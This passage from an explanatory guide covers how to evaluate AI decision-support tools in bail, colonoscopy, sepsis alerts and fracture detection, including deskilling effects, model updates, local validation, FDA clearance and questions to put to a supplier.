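|---|---|---|
| Safe | Returns | Returns |
| Preventable | Fails to appear | Returns |
| Hopeless | Fails to appear | Fails to appear |
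| Backlash | Returns | Fails to appear |

The method treats bail as correct for both the preventable and the hopeless, although bail helps only with the preventable. This is a serious objection if Griffin and colleagues are right that bail deters only about 5% of people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that many arguments for and against cash bail also depend on its effects on the individual, such as whether it punishes people for being poor or deters them from misbehaving.

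Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. They argue that it is reasonable to judge the score by what people do when released, because it was built to predict that, and that considering both outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without bail, so they can't tell who belongs to which type.

However, they don't need to for some ways of counting harm. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) studies **additive** losses, which are the sum of a part that depends on what would happen under release and a part that depends on what would happen under bail. When there are only two options, any additive loss ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss, which depends only on the decision and what actually followed. The earlier calculation used this idea to replace a penalty for each false alarm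 with a credit for each correct release.

A court could therefore count every missed hearing as 1, with or without bail, and every unnecessary bail decision as *r*. Suppose that in the invented trial, 30 of the 200 people given bail without the score, and 33 of the 220 given bail with it, still failed to appear. Total missed hearings then fall from 190 to 181, a drop of 9 instead of 12, while unnecessary bail still rises by 8. The score now helps only if unnecessary bail is less than 1.125 times as bad as a missed hearing, down from 1.5. The comparison needs no further assumptions, because the court can count missed hearings in both groups.

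Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the researchers would also need to know what people given bail would have done without it, and what released people would have done with it. In a second trial of the same score, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, Imai and colleagues add the assumption that when two people whose files are alike get different decisions, the difference is effectively due to chance. The released person can then stand in for the one given bail, and vice versa.

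This assumption is more believable in Utah than in most places. Judges there made the first bail decision from documents alone, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same documents, including the police officer's account of the arrest. They used a language model to turn each account into numbers so that they could use its contents when comparing cases.

Without the extra assumption, researchers could learn almost nothing about the score alone from the Utah data. Judges who did not see the score set bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 9.4% in Dane County. Even with both groups' data, the range for the difference in error rates would be more than 90 percentage points wide if misses and false alarms counted equally. The assumption replaces that range with a single estimate, which could be wrong if judges relied on something outside the file, such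 as their memory of a defendant from an earlier case.

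## Checking whether the result lasts

A trial like the ones in Dane County and Utah measures how particular experts used one version of a model, in one place, for a limited time. Afterwards, the experts get used to the model, its developers update it, and organisations elsewhere adopt it. After any of these changes, the trial's result may no longer apply.

### Four effects of repeated use

A doctor who has used a model for a year may respond to it differently from one who has just started. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of such models from January 2023 onwards. Only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with use or persisted after the model was removed. An AI tool read the papers first and one researcher corrected its work, so the count may be slightly off.

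Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial could measure. The accuracies below are invented, and all describe doctors working in the same month.

| Doctors' experience of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Have never used it | 80% |
| Are using it for the first time | 84% |
| Are using it after a year of regular use | 82% |
| Are working without it after a year of regular use | 76% |

The **immediate effect** (+4 percentage points here) compares first use with never having used the model. The **habituation effect** (−2 points) compares long use with first use. Their sum is the **global effect** (+2 points), which compares long use with never having used the model. The **skilling effect** (−4 points) compares doctors who have just lost the model with doctors who never had it. A negative skilling effect is called **deskilling**.

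A short trial would measure the initial gain of 4 points, twice the lasting gain of 2. If a hospital switched the model off after a year, accuracy would fall from 82% to 76%, and the hospital might conclude that the model had been adding 6 points. Only 2 of those points are an improvement over doctors who never had the model. The other 4 make up for accuracy the doctors lost by using it.

The effects can also suggest what to change. If a model does harm at first and helps later, experts should practise with it before they use it on real cases. If the benefit fades, experts may be following the model too readily or ignoring it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which.

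A model's benefits can fade over the course of a working day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, some of them done with software that marks possible growths on the video. With the software, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without it, they found adenomas in about 40% throughout the day. Ordinary tiredness would probably have lowered the rate without the software too, so repeated alerts are a plausible cause of the drop, although patients later in the day may also have been different.

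### Staggered starts and stops

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning experts to different schedules. A three-month trial would need six groups:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Model | Model | Model |
| Never | No model | No model | No model |
| Start in month 2 | No model | Model | Model |
| Start in month 3 | No model | No model | Model |
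| Stop in month 2 | Model | No model | No model |
| Stop in month 3 | Model | Model | No model |

In month 3, researchers compare three groups of doctors with the "never" group. The difference for the "always" group is the global effect, the difference for doctors who have just started using the model is the immediate effect, and the difference for those who have just stopped is the skilling effect. All the doctors are working in the same month, so a busy season or a change in patients affects both sides of each comparison equally.

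The drawback is that few doctors start or stop in any one month. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 76% with 80% power takes about 1,700 decisions in each group, before allowing for differences between doctors. A smaller trial could keep only the "always" and "never" groups until the last month, then switch half of each. This would measure all four effects, but only once, at the end.

Many trials instead randomise each case, so every expert has the model for about half of their cases and never gets as used to it as they would if they always had it. Suppose a model is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and doctors who always have it come to follow it 20 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their overall accuracy rises by 16 points from the cases the model gets right and falls by 4 from the cases it gets wrong, a net gain of 12. If doctors who have it for half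 their cases come to follow it only 10 points more often, they gain 6 points, and the trial underestimates the model's long-run benefit by 6 points.

If false alerts instead wear doctors out, so that they follow the model 20 points less often, the trial overestimates the benefit by 6 points. If doctors learn to follow good advice 20 points more often and bad advice 20 points less often, the trial underestimates the benefit by 10 points. These figures follow from Wang and Baiocchi's formulas, which leave out deskilling because they assume that doctors' unassisted accuracy stays the same.

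The staggered design avoids these biases, but its estimates vary more by chance. Wang and Baiocchi simulated trials in which experts came to rely more on the model. Even when long use changed how often experts followed the model by 20 percentage points, the staggered design needed more than about 175 experts to estimate the overall effect better than randomising cases did. For a 10-point change, it needed more than about 830. Half the trials they reviewed had 89 experts or fewer. A small trial that needs only the overall effect should therefore assign each expert to have the model always or never.

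### A fall in detection after AI arrived

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 and used it on randomly chosen days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

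| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of detection were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies.

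After AI was introduced, doctors found more with it than without it, but less than they had found before its introduction. Neither difference was statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit because their comparison groups included doctors whose unassisted work had already got worse. Zhou (2025) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

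The before-and-after design can't rule out other explanations. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas anyway. The patients in the two periods also differed. The researchers didn't know why 37% of them were having a colonoscopy, and had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

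Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that a fall in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". But a heavier workload could have had the same effect, since the suspension of screening freed up time at every centre. Data from similar clinics that had no AI in those months would have helped to separate the two explanations.

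Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with an average of 28 years' experience were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But that much experience also makes it less likely that they forgot how to spot adenomas in that time. It is more plausible that they paid less attention on days without AI, and the researchers suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and focused without it.

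### Later evidence on deskilling

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
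|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. But the study doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their colonoscopies before and after AI were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss.

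Pedersen and colleagues note that the doctors in their study had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention. A hospital whose AI breaks down for a day would still be at risk, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in their work without AI, and the others did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI. The doctors could also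 have improved for other reasons over three years.

Trainees face a different risk, because they may never learn to work without the model. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped these doctors find more adenomas. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for research. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied only six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that those who had trained with AI did better afterwards than those who had trained without it.

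Sánchez searched for direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found only the Polish study. AI can also improve experts' skills. Clinicians in Kenya, for example, learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI could warn them. To find out whether its own experts are losing or gaining skill, an organisation has to measure their unassisted accuracy before introducing the model, and keep some experts without it for a while as a comparison.

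### When developers update the model

Developers update models to fix errors or keep up with changes in the cases. Few hospitals could afford a new trial for every update. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) explains what a trial of one version can show about the next.

Suppose researchers randomly chose which hospitals got a model that warns doctors about sepsis, and recorded how many patients survived. They can run the new version on the same patients' records to see when it would have raised an alert. These results for 1,000 patients are invented:

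| | Patients | Survivors with the old version | Survivors with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version raises an alert | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Both raise an alert | 150 | 120 | 120 to 150 |
| Only the new version raises an alert | 50 | 43 | 0 to 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 923 | 880 to 960 |

When neither version raises an alert, Chen and Oberst assume that doctors act as they would without a model, so survival stays the same. When both raise one, survival depends on how seriously doctors take it. If the new version is more reliable, they should take its alerts at least as seriously as the old version's, so at least 120 patients should survive. No doctor in the trial received an alert about patients like the last 50, so the trial can't show how many of them would survive.

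The range of 880 to 960 is too wide to show whether the new version is better than the old one. If the hospital assumes that an extra alert never makes a patient worse off, at least 43 of the last 50 survive, so the total is at least 923 and the new version is no worse than the old. An update that only removes alerts is easier to judge, because the hospitals without the model show what happens to such patients when nobody gets an alert.

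Predictions about a future version of a model need to account for its reliability, because doctors would soon ignore a system that raised an alert for every patient. Suppose researchers ran a trial in which one group of hospitals got such a system and another group got no alerts. They would learn little about how doctors would respond to a good system. But if they ignored reliability, they would wrongly conclude that they could predict the effect of any future version, because they had seen every type of patient both with and without an alert.

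If the new version is less reliable than the old one, doctors may pay less attention to its alerts. The old trial can't show how much worse the results might be, so the hospital needs a new one. It also needs a new trial if the update produces alerts for many patients of a kind that never had them before, or replaces alerts with something else, such as written advice.

A more accurate version of a model can lead to worse outcomes. In a simulation, Chen and Oberst compared two updates to a model that predicts a disease. Based on the figures they assumed, the first update made correct predictions for 62.5% of patients and the second for 47.5%, but 48% of patients survived with the first and 71% with the second. The more accurate update raised alerts for the patients most likely to fall ill, but doctors were already watching them, so the alerts did little good. The other update raised alerts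 for patients doctors might have overlooked. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but real models can have the same problem.

Chen and Oberst recommend testing at least two versions in the original trial. This covers more combinations of patient and output and lets researchers test the assumptions. For example, patients for whom neither version raises an alert should do equally well with either version or with no model. If they do worse with a model, doctors may be treating the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. Deskilling would break the same assumption, because doctors who had come to depend on the model would act differently than if they had never used it. So far, Chen and Oberst have shown the method only on simulated data.

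### Checking a model in a new place

Colonoscopy also shows how much results can differ between places. In 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* reports a similar improvement at a rural medical centre, from 30.1% to 35.8% after it introduced AI, but this was another before-and-after comparison and included only three doctors. In a trial of 1,373 people summarised in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, however, the rates were 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without, because the doctors already found so many adenomas that AI could help them little.

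An organisation can start by running the model silently on its own cases. The break-even point is the accuracy at which the harm from the model's wrong outputs equals the benefit from its right ones. If the model's accuracy on these cases is below that point, the organisation should not go further. If the accuracy is high enough, the next step is a short comparison with the organisation's own experts.

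That comparison has to be large enough to detect a realistic gain. Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried AI for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit did not continue with the system. However, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.83 to 1.56, which includes the average gain in the 44 trials, an odds ratio of about 1.39. The result was therefore compatible with AI working as well there as elsewhere. A hospital needs about 590 colonoscopies with AI and 590 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

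A large organisation can build the comparison into its rollout. If there isn't enough equipment for every site at first, a lottery is a fair way to choose which sites get it early. The US Veterans Health Administration put colonoscopy AI in 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 others. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that adenoma detection rose significantly across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, whatever the doctor's skill. According to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the study had no data on advanced growths or on whether doctors used the AI in each procedure. A quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed worried about relying on the AI too much.

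### Withholding the model from a random few

A test before adoption can't show whether the benefit will last. An organisation can keep measuring the benefit by withholding the model's output from experts in a small random share of cases and comparing the results with those from the other cases. The difference will shrink if the model gets worse or experts start to ignore it.

One objection is that if the model helps, people whose cases go without it get worse decisions. The Polish clinics faced this problem when they switched their AI on and off by date. Budzyń and colleagues report that an ethics committee approved the trial and that patients did not have to give consent, partly because the AI was an approved, minimally invasive device. They also argue that colonoscopy with or without AI is routine care, so no patient received less than an accepted standard.

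That reply is a good one while experts still disagree about whether the model helps. It weakens as the evidence of benefit grows, and weakens further if experts have come to depend on the model. In the invented example, unassisted doctors were right 80% of the time before the hospital adopted the model and 76% after a year of using it, so a patient whose doctor goes without the model would get worse care than if the hospital had never adopted it.

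The other reply is that never withholding the model has risks too. If it starts to do harm, nobody may notice, and the harm will reach every patient instead of a few. An organisation can also keep the cost of checking low. Suppose doctors are right 82% of the time with the model and 76% without it, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

| Share of cases without the model | Total cases needed | Cases without the model | Extra wrong decisions |
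|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,440 | 720 | 43 |
| 5% | 8,300 | 410 | 25 |

Withholding the model from 5% of cases leads to fewer wrong decisions, but getting an answer takes almost six times as long. The hospital should set a limit in advance so that it stops withholding the model once the benefit is clear, and exclude cases where a mistake could be fatal.

Because of deskilling, the 6-point difference also overstates how much the hospital gained by adopting the model. Withholding the model from experts who already use it can't correct for that.

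Regular work without the model may not be enough to keep experts in practice. The Polish doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

When withholding the model's output is no longer acceptable, the expert can record a decision before seeing it, as in a sequential reader study. This has the same weaknesses as that design, but every patient still gets the benefit of the model. When an update arrives, the hospital can also randomly assign cases to the old or the new version, which tests the update without leaving any expert unassisted.

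## What evidence is enough to rely on a model

Few doctors or social workers can run all of these tests themselves. They usually have to decide whether to rely on a model using a supplier's studies and perhaps a short local check. They also can't inspect how the model works. Many current models contain billions of adjustable numbers, and even their developers often can't explain why a particular patient got a particular score. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether this lack of explanation matters once tests have shown that a model helps.

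### Is a demonstrated benefit enough?

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes two views of when a doctor may rely on a model's output. On the Validation View, a doctor may use the output if the model has passed the same kind of safety and reliability tests as drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor also needs an explanation of why the model produced that output.

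*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) summarises a 2019 argument by the philosopher Alex John London that hospitals should validate a model as they would a treatment, preferably by a randomised trial. He reasoned that medicine and machine learning both produce tools that work before anyone understands why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

A convincing explanation can be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, because they believed that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. In later trials, women lived just as long after smaller operations.

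Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took a similar position in 2021. In a passage that Holm quotes, they call for "thorough and rigorous validation" in many different populations, with evidence that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not fare worse. A supplier who can offer only a high AUROC does not meet this standard.

A model can pass a test for one question and then mislead people who use it for another. For example, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have turned away patients who urgently needed treatment. Testing the model on more past records would not have revealed the problem, since the prediction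 was correct in those too. Researchers noticed it because they could read the rules that a simpler model had learned from the same data.

A defender of the Validation View can reply that nobody had validated the model for sending patients home, and that a trial of that decision would have exposed the error. But the trial would have done so by harming patients, so developers have good reason to inspect a model before any trial. Grote gives another example, in which models that seemed to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders. Neither case shows that a doctor needs an explanation for every patient.

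### Reasons an expert can check in each case

Holm argues that doctors need an explanation of a model's output when they are supposed to decide with the patient. Suppose a model ranks removing both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer, and she asks why she shouldn't have a smaller operation. If her doctor can answer only that the model is usually right, she can't make an informed choice. Holm accepts that a validated output may be enough for some other decisions.

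The available explanations may not give the real reasons for a model's output. Most are **post hoc**, meaning a second program estimates afterwards which parts of the input mattered. For a scan, this often produces a heat map colouring the most influential areas. The map shows a doctor where to look but not what the model detected there, and she may assume the model detected what she sees. Grote cites tests in which heat maps often stayed much the same when researchers replaced a trained model with an untrained one.

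Holm replies that a simplified account can still explain something. The ideal gas law helps explain how real gases behave, although no real gas obeys it exactly. But physicists know when the gas law is accurate enough to use, while doctors rarely know when a heat map is. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still describes current methods as unstable and insufficiently tested in clinics.

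Experts may also accept a false explanation because it sounds right. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 students whether they would recommend invented image-recognition models. Each model came with a highlighted image and a score for how faithfully the highlighting reflected what the model did. On chest X-rays, the doctors' recommendations depended on whether the highlighted area made medical sense, not on the faithfulness score. Students who had just learned to tell male from female butterflies judged butterfly models in the same way, so the cause seems to be knowledge of the subject, not medical training.

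It is reasonable to reject a model when the highlighting shows that it relies on the wrong part of an image, provided the highlighting is faithful. It is a mistake to approve a model because its highlighting looks sensible if that highlighting has almost nothing to do with how the model works. The study was small, and the participants were new to the faithfulness score and might learn to use it with practice. Still, the result resembles the child-welfare screeners' habit of trusting scores that matched their intuition.

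An explanation can make errors harder to spot. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes an experiment in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious mistakes when they could see its formula. In the fraud-review experiment, explanations made analysts more confident without significantly improving their decisions. A supplier who claims that explanations help should therefore run a paired comparison of decisions made with and without them.

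Holm is right about the woman with breast cancer, but a heat map would not help her much. She needs to know how likely the cancer is to return, what trials of each operation have found and how each would affect her life. If her doctor can't tell her these things, the model's ranking is not enough to justify the operation.

### Why a trial of a model may not apply elsewhere

Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, accept that randomised trials are the best way to measure a model's average effect. They doubt that a trial's result will hold in other hospitals, and Grote later argued that this is a bigger problem for models than for drugs. A tablet contains the same substance everywhere, while a model's accuracy can change with the camera or the way a hospital labels its data.

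Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists in development. When eleven clinics in Thailand used it, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, many because of poor lighting. Staff asked the affected patients to come back another day. A trial that counted only patients with usable images would have over-represented well-equipped clinics and, probably, richer patients.

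The effect also depends on who uses the model. Genin and Grote discuss a study of skin-cancer diagnosis in which less experienced doctors benefited significantly from an AI's advice. They often accepted it when it contradicted their own diagnosis, even if they had been confident. Experienced doctors gained little, and when they gave up a diagnosis they had been confident about, the change tended to be a mistake. A trial with mostly junior doctors would therefore overstate the benefit for a department of specialists.

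Several early trials had only four to eight doctors. If three senior and three junior doctors are split at random into two groups of three, there is a 1-in-10 chance that all the senior doctors end up in the same group. The trial then couldn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seniority.

A trial's comparison group may not resemble ordinary practice either. Researchers in one colonoscopy trial gave the comparison group a sham system that deliberately flagged bubbles, faeces and other harmless things, so that doctors wouldn't know whether they had real AI support. Genin and Grote object that this compares AI with "algorithmic sabotage" and so tends to exaggerate the AI's benefit.

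But drug trials have similar problems. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) cites registry studies of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in which about 40% of patients would not have qualified for the trials that supported their treatments. Doctors still have to treat those patients, and few hospitals could run a trial of every drug they use.

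A model is easier to check locally than a drug, because a hospital can run it on its own cases without showing staff the output or affecting anyone's care. Doubts about whether a trial applies are therefore a reason to add a local check rather than ignore the trial. The check matters most where the equipment, patients or staff differ from those in the trial.

### What doctors ask for and what they act on

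For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked each to imagine an unexpected warning, such as an alarm that a patient's heart was about to stop. The clinicians wanted to know which facts had led to the warning and when the model was weak. They could accept an inaccurate model if they understood why it fell short. They would not keep using a model just because it was accurate overall. It also had to fit their own judgment and prove right about their own patients.

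These clinicians already knew something about machine learning and were describing what they would want from a system they had not used. They sensibly want to know a model's limits, but their own patients are a poor test of its accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of being right on at least eight of a doctor's first ten cases.

Doctors may behave quite differently. Hussain and colleagues gave 32 doctors 12 invented myeloma cases and asked them to choose between two treatments, red and blue. The doctors first saw the results of a simulated trial, which always favoured red. They then saw a model's predictions for the individual patient. Finally, they learned how well the model's training data represented such patients and how the model had performed in outside tests. They made a choice at each step.

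In one case, the trial applied to the patient but the model predicted no survival benefit from red. On seeing this prediction, 21 of the 32 doctors switched to blue. In another, the model also predicted worse side effects from red, and 28 switched. Because the patients were invented, nobody can show that these choices were wrong. A good prediction for one patient may deserve more weight than a trial's average result, but the doctors did not yet know whether this model's predictions were good.

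In a third case, the patient would not have qualified for the trial, and 23 doctors switched to blue after seeing the model's prediction. They then learned that the model's training data had not included similar patients. Their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again. Staying with blue may have been reasonable, since the trial did not cover this patient either. It is more worrying that the doctors were largely unable to describe the validation they had read about, even though favorable information about it had raised their ratings of the model's reliability.

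Half of these doctors were still training in general medicine, and only 11% of those invited took part, so other doctors may behave differently. Even so, the organisation should check the evidence for a model before anyone sees the model's output, rather than leave that evidence in an information panel and expect a busy doctor to weigh it for each patient.

### Which evidence supports which claim

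How much evidence an organisation needs depends on what the supplier claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks cases well | Accuracy on recent local cases | Whether experts will use the output well |
| Experts make better decisions with it | A paired comparison with similar experts | Whether they will use it the same way in live work, and whether anyone will be better off |
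| People are better off | A live randomised trial that measures outcomes | Whether the benefit will last, and whether there are rare harms |

Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) warn in *Beyond Perfect Scores* that when a study takes thousands of images from only a few dozen patients or samples, a model may learn to recognise the sample instead of the disease. To check for this, they randomly swap the labels between whole samples, so that some healthy samples are labelled diseased, and retrain the model. If it still scores as well, its original accuracy is no evidence that it can detect the disease.

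If people act on the model's percentages, local data should also show its **calibration**, which is how well those percentages match what happens. Among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the condition. The AUROC doesn't measure this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10% would treat fewer people.

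People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for a further one. The second Kenyan trial is evidence that a model improved ratings of care, but not that it made patients healthier. Similarly, MASAI is evidence that a model saved radiologists' time, but not that it prevented deaths.

An organisation can sometimes rely on a model without a live trial. If doctors already know that treating a broken hip helps, good evidence that a model leads them to find more broken hips may be enough. Evidence about outcomes matters more when it is unclear whether acting helps, as with treating small growths in the bowel or investigating families.

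### Errors too rare for a study to find

None of these studies can rule out a rare but severe error. Suppose a hospital uses a model on 300 patients and nothing goes badly wrong. If the true rate of severe errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

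*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model makes no severe errors in 300 test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its severe error rate is about 1%. A hospital that used the model on 10,000 patients a year could therefore have up to about 100 severe errors a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a severe error.

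The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for small groups. If 2% of patients have a metal implant that can cause the model to make errors, 300 cases will include only about six such patients. Six cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in that group.

Experts make severe errors without a model too, so the hospital needs to know whether they make more with it. A trial would need about 23,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1 severe error per 1,000 cases to 2.

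Since few trials are that large, organisations have to look for severe errors after they start using a model. Staff may not report the errors they notice, as seems to have happened in Kano. Instead of relying on their reports, a county could review every case in which a child went to hospital with an injury soon after a team screened out a referral. Reviewers would check what the score was and whether it had influenced the team. The county should also decide in advance who can switch the model off and what would make them do so.

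Limits on use can reduce the harm from errors that nobody has found yet. A hospital might wait to use the model for patients with implants until it has tested the model on enough of them. A county might require a second person to review any decision to screen out a referral about a baby, even when the model's score is low.

### What clearance by a regulator shows

In the United States, most medical AI reaches the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices on 5 September 2026, of which 96.2% had used this route. Another 2.5% had used De Novo classification, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Only 1.3% had gone through premarket approval, the strictest process.

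FDA clearance does not mean that a device improves patients' health. A researcher named Ordóñez calls it "the beginning of due diligence, not the end" in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The medical information service epocrates describes a study that linked only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices to a registered prospective trial. Only 12 had posted results on the US trial registry.

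Another analysis, reported by RAPS (2025), covered the 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. For almost a quarter, the company stated that it had done no clinical performance study, and for nearly a fifth, the documents did not make clear whether it had done one. The lack of a study does not show that a device is useless, and some devices on the list are scanners or other equipment that happens to contain AI. Some cleared products have good evidence about decisions, because the FDA generally recommends a reader study for software that marks abnormalities on scans, so a hospital has to look up what the company tested.

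Problems can also appear after clearance. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* cites a review showing that companies eventually recalled 5.8% of 691 cleared devices, mostly because of software faults.

A medical device in the EU needs a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets EU requirements. For most software that informs medical decisions, an independent organisation called a notified body first checks the manufacturer's evidence, which does not have to include a randomised trial. According to a 2026 article on the business site MyBusinessFuture, there is no public list of AI devices with a CE mark, so a European hospital may have to ask the supplier what evidence exists. The article also reports that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not take effect until 2027, so a CE mark from 2026 does not show that a product meets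 them.

Child-welfare scores and bail scores are not medical devices, so a county or court that wants to use one has to judge the evidence without a medical regulator's help.

### What reporting guidelines require

Two guidelines set out what researchers should publish about studies of medical AI. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials. Researchers should state which version of the model they tested, how they handled poor or missing data, how people used the output, and what errors they found. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the small live studies that usually come before a large trial, and it puts more weight on the users. Researchers should report who used the system, how they learned to use it, and how often they followed it. They should also report any safety problems or changes to the system during the study.

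Both are useful checklists for a buyer, who can ask the supplier about any missing item. But they cover how fully researchers describe a study, not how well they designed it. Genin and Grote point out that the extension of CONSORT to AI does not prescribe a method. A study can follow every item and still have the wrong comparison group or show that the model does harm.

Researchers don't always follow the guidelines either. Olsen reports in *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning tools* that none of the 41 trials in an early review fully met CONSORT-AI. Many of those trials probably began before the guideline appeared, so the review is weak evidence about current practice.

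### Ten questions about a supplier's evidence

Suppose a small hospital is considering software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. Emergency doctors would use it at night, when no radiologist is on duty. The hospital takes 12,000 of these X-rays a year, and 10% show a fracture.

In this invented example, the supplier's dossier includes a 510(k) clearance and an AUROC of 0.96 on 20,000 X-rays from two university hospitals. In a reader study, 12 radiologists judged 240 X-rays, half of them with fractures. With the software, their sensitivity rose from 80% to 88% and their specificity fell from 90% to 86%. The dossier also includes a pilot with 300 live cases and no serious errors, and a survey in which 92% of users said the software helped them.

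1. **What is the supplier claiming?** It promises healthier patients. The reader study is its best evidence, and it can support only a claim about decisions. The survey supports neither.
2. **Did the researchers register the study and its main measure in advance?** AuntMinnie reports Ordóñez's advice to ask for the registration number and the primary endpoint. The dossier has neither, so the supplier may have chosen the most flattering result.
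3. **Do the people in the study resemble our staff?** They were radiologists. Emergency doctors might gain more from the software, or they might be easier to mislead.
4. **What was the comparison?** The radiologists also read the X-rays without the software, which is the right baseline for a hospital where a doctor has to make the decision.
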